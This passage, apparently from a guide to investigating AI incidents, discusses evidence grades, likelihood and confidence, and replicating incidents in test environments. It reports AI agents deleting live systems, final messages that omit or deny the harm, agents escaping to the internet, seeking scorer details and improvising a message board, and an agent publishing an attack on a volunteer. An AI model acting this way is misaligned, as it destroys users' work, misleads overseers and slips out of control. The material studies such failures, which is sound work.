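| The motive was the ExploitGym test | OpenAI, 21 July | One company's reading of its own records | Transcripts showing an unrelated aim | Held, though the agents mostly wanted details of the scorer |
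| Anthropic had three incidents | Anthropic, 30 July | One company's search | A fourth incident | Overturned on 9 September |

Some entries may never get a result. AI Investigations, an open website for people who look into AI incidents, labels its file on the matplotlib incident "attribution blocked" and treats uncertainty as a finding. Unlike with an empty cell, the next reader can see from such a label that somebody looked for an answer and why the search failed.

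Raftari sorts evidence into three grades. Level A is first-hand evidence from someone involved, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable journalism that clearly attributes what it reports. Level C is unverified synthesis, inference, or wording found only in an AI-generated answer. Raftari allows Level C evidence to raise questions but not to establish facts.

The grades are useful for tracking where a claim came from, but they don't measure whether it is true. OpenAI's first account of how its agents reached the internet was Level A but had a step wrong, while Reuters' dates for the intrusion were Level B and right. Level C also groups a tested inference like Willison's with something a chatbot made up. An analyst who uses the grades still has to ask who benefits from each claim and who could have contradicted it.

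Raftari introduced the grades partly because of what he calls "source laundering". An AI-generated summary may put a publisher's name next to a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports, and readers take the name as verification of the whole paragraph. He examined one such summary of the Hugging Face incident. The summary had the broad outline right, including the internal test and the message sharing, but he warned readers not to accept its exact totals, named laws or claims about government reactions without a source for each. Writers can avoid the problem by opening the source, looking for the sentence that supports the claim, and dropping the claim if there isn't one.

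### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which writers often confuse. Likelihood is how probable it is that something happened, and the directive gives each term a range: "likely" means 55 to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence is how well supported that judgement is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a stranger's story a 50% chance of being true, but with low confidence, because there is no evidence either way and one phone call could completely change the estimate.

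ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. For the matplotlib case, a writer could write: "The agent probably published the attack without being told to. Confidence in this judgement is low, because the best evidence is the word of an anonymous operator who had a reason to lie." The first sentence gives the likelihood, which Scott Shambaugh put at 75%, and the second explains why readers shouldn't rely on it.

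The National Intelligence University found that agencies and analysts applied confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 didn't define them. "High confidence" therefore means little unless the writer explains the basis for it. Anthropic used the phrase when it attributed the espionage campaign to the Chinese state, but gave readers nothing to judge it by.

ODNI also asks analysts to separate information from their own assumptions, identify findings that would change a judgement, and explain any change from what they published before. An outsider can do all of this without access to logs.

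### Rewriting one sentence

A reader of the headlines in February 2026 might have written:

> Amazon's AI decided to delete a live system and took AWS down for 13 hours.

The sentence makes claims about actor, mechanism, cause and extent, and they don't have equal support.

The easiest error to correct is "took AWS down". Both sides agree that the failure hit one cost-tracking service in part of mainland China.

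> Amazon's AI decided to delete a live system, and a cost-tracking service failed in part of mainland China for 13 hours.

The length of the outage and the deletion both come from the Financial Times and need an attribution.

> A cost-tracking service at AWS failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the failure lasted 13 hours and that, according to four people familiar with the matter, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the system it was working on.

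The claim still suggests that Kiro alone was to blame. The engineer's permissions were probably a necessary condition too. The claim should include the date and give Amazon's account alongside that of the newspaper's sources.

In mid-December 2025 a cost-tracking service at AWS failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the failure lasted 13 hours. It also reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon has confirmed neither detail. It says AI tools were involved by coincidence and that the engineer using them had broader permissions than expected.

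The new version is over five times as long as the original. A writer with room for only one sentence could use "An Amazon service failed in part of China in December 2025 while an engineer was using AI tools". Both sides accept that sentence, though it leaves out the most interesting allegation.

### Rebuilding an incident without the logs

Outsiders who can't see the logs can sometimes build a copy of the situation and see what an agent does in it. Wang and colleagues call their system for this ROGUE-AI. It treats a news report as a claim that some hazard made an agent cause harm, and builds two offline environments that are meant to differ only in that hazard. For example, after a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the report blamed a database that the development work shared with the live site. In one copy the software's tests use the live database,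 and in the other they use a temporary one. The effect of the hazard on a given model is:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Ordinary code checks the files and records afterwards to determine whether harm occurred, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models caused harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. That is strong evidence that hazards of this kind can cause such failures.

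Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step of the Hugging Face incident, when agents began asking each other for help. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because the key they needed had gone to another agent. A line in a configuration file mentioned a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Eleven of the 35 blocked agents posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read what others had written. When the same line listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

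In the experiment, a blocked task and a listed message board were enough to make some agents start using the board. This doesn't show that the same conditions produced the behaviour at OpenAI. The agents there were different models with different instructions, and they made their message board out of a package proxy instead of having one ready to use.

The paper reports a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that so large a difference would arise by chance, but that figure is valid only if the agents acted independently. They were reading each other's posts, so one early request may have encouraged the rest. The paper also reports that 39 of 50 blocked agents posted despite a rule against messaging. That figure isn't comparable with the 11 of 35, because those runs included an extra sentence about scoring that wasn't in the reports.

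Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the escape and the attack, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

A successful replication is weaker evidence about the original event than it may seem, because different conditions may produce the same result. Suppose a replication would succeed with probability 0.8 if the suspected condition caused the original event, and 0.5 if something else did. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a success raises an initial probability of 50% to about 62%.

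A failed replication is also hard to interpret. At first, 51 of the 108 replications did not work with the five models. Of these, 23 later worked with older or weaker models, and 16 worked after changes such as more time or a product detail that the report had left out. The 12 that never worked include EchoLeak, a flaw that certainly existed. A version of Amazon's Kiro deletion also failed. The press reports give the destructive command but almost nothing about what led up to it, so the builders had to guess the rest.

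AI Investigations advises people who re-run a model to treat their findings as "rates, not facts". An analyst could accurately write that "current models placed in a similar situation did this in a quarter of runs", but not that "this is what happened".

Replication is better suited to choosing remedies. Wang and colleagues took tests in which models had repeatedly caused harm and added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to 2.5% of sessions (1 in 40), compared with 58% when the warning gave only the fact. A company can use a result like that without knowing exactly why an earlier agent failed.

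### Whether to wait for the official report

One objection is that outsiders should wait until the developer or an official investigator has reported, because investigators with access can answer questions that outsiders can only guess at. Raftari points out that a mistaken attribution can misdirect the repair work. It can also damage an innocent person or company, and a correction may not reach everyone who saw the original. In the Hugging Face case, someone who had waited until 26 August would not have written that OpenAI's agents were only trying to get the test's answers, or that there were one or two of them.

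The objection assumes that an official report is coming. AI Investigations found that nobody had conducted or published a formal investigation into any of the incidents in its three case files. When there is a report, the company that failed often writes it and may also have chosen the dates and the questions. Readers who waited until 26 August would have had two accounts from inside OpenAI that disagreed about the motive.

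Evidence can also disappear in the meantime. Many of Grok's replies survive only because users saved them, and the operator of the matplotlib agent deleted the machine it ran on. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to collect material at once, even if they publish no conclusions. People who run similar systems have to decide whether to change something now, and analysis that arrives after that decision is no use to them. ODNI treats timeliness as a separate standard for this reason.

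How long to wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Let B be the benefit of publishing a claim if it is true, C the harm of publishing it if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. Publishing does more good than harm on average if:

p > C / (B + C)

B might be ten times C for a warning that other companies should check their settings, since an unnecessary check takes little effort. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. C might be 19 times B for a claim that names a person as responsible for an attack, which raises the threshold to 95%.

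In the matplotlib case, there was enough evidence on the day the article appeared to warn other volunteers that agents might publish attacks on them. Naming the operator has a higher threshold, which no public evidence has come close to meeting.
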